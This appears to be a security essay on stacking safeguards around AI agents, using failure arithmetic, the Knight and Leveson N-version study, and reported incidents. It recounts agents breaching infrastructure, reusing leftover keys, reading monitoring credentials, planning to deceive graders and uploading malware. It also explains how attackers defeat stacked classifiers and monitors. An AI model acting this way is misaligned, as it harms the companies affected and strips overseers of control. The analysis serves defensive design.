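Suppose a company protects its customer file with three best-effort safeguards: a well-trained model, a classifier that checks the agent's actions and another that checks its outgoing email. Each misses 5% of attempts to send the file out. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one safeguard doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

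0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from something that defeats all three, such as a disguise that none of them recognises. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A tenth of 5% is 0.5%, so about 1 attempt in 200 gets through, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly change that.

| Safeguards | Let through if misses are independent | Let through if a tenth of misses are shared |
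|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |

Reducing the shared part of the failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the chance that three safeguards all fail to about 1 in 1,600. After the second or third safeguard, an engineer therefore gains more by removing what the safeguards have in common than by adding another.

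The difference matters much more when attempts are repeated. For 700 independent attempts, the retry formula used earlier for prompt injection gives about an 8% chance of at least one success if the miss rate is 1 in 8,000, and about a 97% chance if it is 1 in 200. The miss rates are only illustrative, but 700 is roughly the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Attackers who share what they learn

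Treating the 700 attempts as independent favors the defender, because once one agent finds a flaw, every other agent can use it. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on their message board. Agents that run later can also benefit. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents built on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used these to gain administrator access again without finding a new flaw.

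Attackers also benefit from knowing which safeguard stopped them. If the three safeguards fail independently and an attacker learns only that an attempt failed, success takes 8,000 tries on average. If the attacker can see which safeguard stopped each attempt, and can keep the part of the attack that beat the earlier ones, each safeguard takes about 20 tries, or 60 in total. An attacker with this feedback can defeat stacked classifiers one at a time.

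A system can withhold the feedback by giving the same vague refusal every time. But honest agents then lose the explanation, which helps them find a safer route in Claude Code's auto mode.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system accepts the answer most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

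Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

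Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The programmers probably made the same mistakes separately rather than copying them, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Each program had to decide, for instance, whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers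 round numbers.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs, and concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The tenfold excess may be particular to this program, but one counterexample is enough to show that writing versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

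Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made each one much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. An agent and a classifier built on closely related models could have the same problem.

### Attacks that are hard for every safeguard

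Safeguards can fail together even if they have no part in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to recognise, and each safeguard misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses 41% of those. The average miss rate is still 5%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

Suppose also that each safeguard catches or misses a given attack independently of the others. A hard attack still gets past all three about 6.9% of the time (0.41³), so about 1 attack in 145 gets through overall, instead of 1 in 8,000. An attacker who identifies the hard attacks and uses only those will succeed about once in 15 tries. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that their result arose because some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody.

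Developers can test how much their safeguards' failures overlap, but it takes many attempts to get past them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 8,000 gets past all three, testers would need about 24,000 attempts without a success, and those attempts would have to resemble a real attacker's. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. For example, checking a target of one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine.

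### Adding a deterministic safeguard

The arithmetic changes if one of the three safeguards is deterministic. A firewall stops all forbidden packets if its assumptions hold, rather than missing a random 5%. If an assumption is false, an attacker who discovers this may be able to send as many forbidden packets as they like.

Suppose the company replaces one best-effort safeguard with a firewall that blocks the only route out, and there is a 5% chance that the firewall is misconfigured. The table gives the chance that at least one of 700 attempts succeeds.

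| | Best-effort misses independent | A tenth of best-effort misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three best-effort safeguards | 8% | 97% |
| Two best-effort safeguards and a firewall | 4% | 5% |

With the firewall, the chance can't exceed 5% however many times the attacker tries, because repeated attempts don't make a correct setting wrong. Whether the other two safeguards fail together also matters much less. This is a good reason to have at least one deterministic safeguard on every route to serious harm.

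But the 5% is a guess and could be far too low. The flaws that agents found in Artifactory mean the assumptions behind OpenAI's boundary were false from the start. A firewall with a mistake in it also fails for every attempt that uses the mistake, which leaves the company dependent on its best-effort safeguards. And a firewall can't stop the customer file from leaving by a route the company has to keep open, such as email.

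### Blocking an attack or making it tedious

Some safeguards stop an attacker who can't find a way around them, while others only make the attack take longer. An account with a four-digit PIN could have either kind. If the system adds a one-second delay after each wrong guess, trying all 10,000 possibilities takes less than three hours. A thousand agents could do it in ten seconds if the delay applies to each separately. If the system instead locks the account after five wrong guesses in total, the attacker has a 0.05% chance of getting in, no matter how long they're willing to wait or how many agents they use.

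Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic warned in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that safeguards that work by making attacks tedious may become much weaker against attackers who use AI. They had seen Mythos Preview write exploits in hours that professional security testers said would have taken them weeks. In one case, the model turned known Linux flaws into a working attack in less than a day, for under $2,000.

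The same report contains good evidence that several protections together can work. Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's defence in depth. The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine. The protections then forced it to combine two, three or sometimes four flaws, but it still gained full control in nearly a dozen cases.

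The distinction between blocking and slowing is less clear in practice than in the PIN example. Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping "hard barriers", such as a feature that places the kernel at a random location in memory so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. But a second flaw that reveals the location defeats the feature, and Mythos Preview found such flaws. If AI makes finding a second flaw easy, this barrier also only slows attackers.

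A safeguard also has to cover the route the attacker takes. Mythos Preview took full control of a machine running FreeBSD, another operating system, through a 17-year-old memory error in its file-sharing service. The usual protections against that type of error happened not to apply to that code. A list of the system's safeguards would have made it look better protected than it was.

Most best-effort safeguards around AI models do more to slow attackers down than to keep them out. FAR.AI measures how many dollars a jailbreak costs, and the UK's AI Security Institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes. Both numbers can fall as attackers get better tools.

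### Time to notice and time to stop

Delaying an attacker is useful only if somebody takes advantage of the delay. A safeguard that slows an attack down will prevent the harm if

time the attacker needs > time to detect + time to respond.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which one of OpenAI's agents contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An obstacle that delayed the agent for an hour would have held until the monitor flagged the contact, but not until the run was stopped. Faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes, so OpenAI had much more to gain from deciding sooner what to do.

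Detection can also take months. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July dated from April, and a safeguard that only delays a capable agent is unlikely to hold it for that long. But when Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a package registry, the registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. Fifteen real systems had already run it, but more probably would have if it had stayed online.

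Anthropic notes that if a malicious document causes an agent to send data through a service it has permission to use, the log will show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks.

A quick response also limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Take the three best-effort safeguards that let through 1 attempt in 200, and suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of making someone shut down the whole run. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

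0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%,

even with no limit on the number of attempts. If only 1% of failures lead to a shutdown, the chance is about 33%. If none do, it goes back to 97% after 700 attempts and keeps rising. For this calculation, an alert that staff read and set aside, like OpenAI's on June 27, is worth the same as no alert.

### What OpenAI's newer safeguards would have done

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

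OpenAI also reports that, in both ChatGPT and its coding product, the system prompt and software can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Both claims rely on hindsight. OpenAI created the test behind the 100-fold figure after the incident, and it improved its detection when it already knew what the agents had done. Good results on that incident are weak evidence about the next one, which may look different. The 100-fold figure also comes from preliminary experiments, and the tendency may not always fall that far. Anthropic similarly claims that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the three July incidents.

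The claim about paging is still plausible. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to flag. It is less certain that a page would have prevented the breach, since OpenAI had received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities after a three-week test for METR. They examined the monitoring as it stood on July 21, before OpenAI's latest changes. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

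The failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent. With independent failures, a system prompt that prevented 99% of attacks and a monitor that caught 99% would together let through 1 in 10,000. But the failures may be linked, because an agent that disregards its instructions may also be more likely than others to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

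### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concluded from the incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It calls for several overlapping, independent controls to prevent an attack, several to detect it and several to limit the damage. Agents would then have to get past all of them at once. OpenAI also recommends that companies continually use their own AI agents to attack their systems, because changing a setting can break a guarantee that previously held.

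The events of July 19 show how hard it is to make controls independent. After taking over one machine, agents reached login tokens for the services that stored OpenAI's secrets and managed access to its cloud systems. They used these tokens to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. They also read secrets that included login details for the monitoring tool's sensors. A theft from one place therefore threatened both the network boundary and the monitoring, which would appear as separate safeguards on a diagram.

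Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for failures that would affect several parts at once, and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. A company running agents could do the same by listing every password, administrator, machine and shared program, and asking for each one which safeguards would fail if an agent controlled it. For example, if one administrator's account can change both firewalls, the second firewall adds no protection if that account is stolen.

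Separating controls properly can require different software, logins and sometimes staff, which is expensive. It also makes the system harder to understand, and people make more mistakes in systems they don't understand.

### The cost of another safeguard

When any one of several safeguards can block an action, their false alarms add up. If three safeguards each independently block 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 3%. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red whenever the programs disagree. That is sensible for trains, because a stopped train is usually safe, but a company whose AI agents keep stopping may switch a safeguard off.

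Safeguards can also interfere with each other, as when Cowork's virtual machine hid the agent's activity from companies' security software.

The more serious objection is that every added component is something else to attack. Artifactory was partly a safety measure, because with it agents didn't have to connect directly to public registries, but it became their main route to the internet. Direct connections might have been no better, but Artifactory added flaws of its own.

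Monitors are especially exposed because they read text written by the agents they watch. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as other security-critical infrastructure.

An extra safeguard can make a system less safe if it has a flaw that lets attempts bypass the other safeguards. Suppose the existing safeguards let through 0.5% of attempts, and a new monitor would stop 90% of those, leaving 0.05%. If another 1% of attempts can exploit a flaw in the monitor to bypass everything else, the total rises to 1.05%, about twice what it was before. In this example, the monitor makes the system safer only if fewer than 0.45% of attempts can exploit the flaw.

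Engineers can keep that second number down by giving each new safeguard as little power as possible. A capable agent would gain little by taking over a filter that can only drop packets, holds no passwords and runs on its own isolated machine, but a monitor that can log in to every server is one of the first things it would attack.
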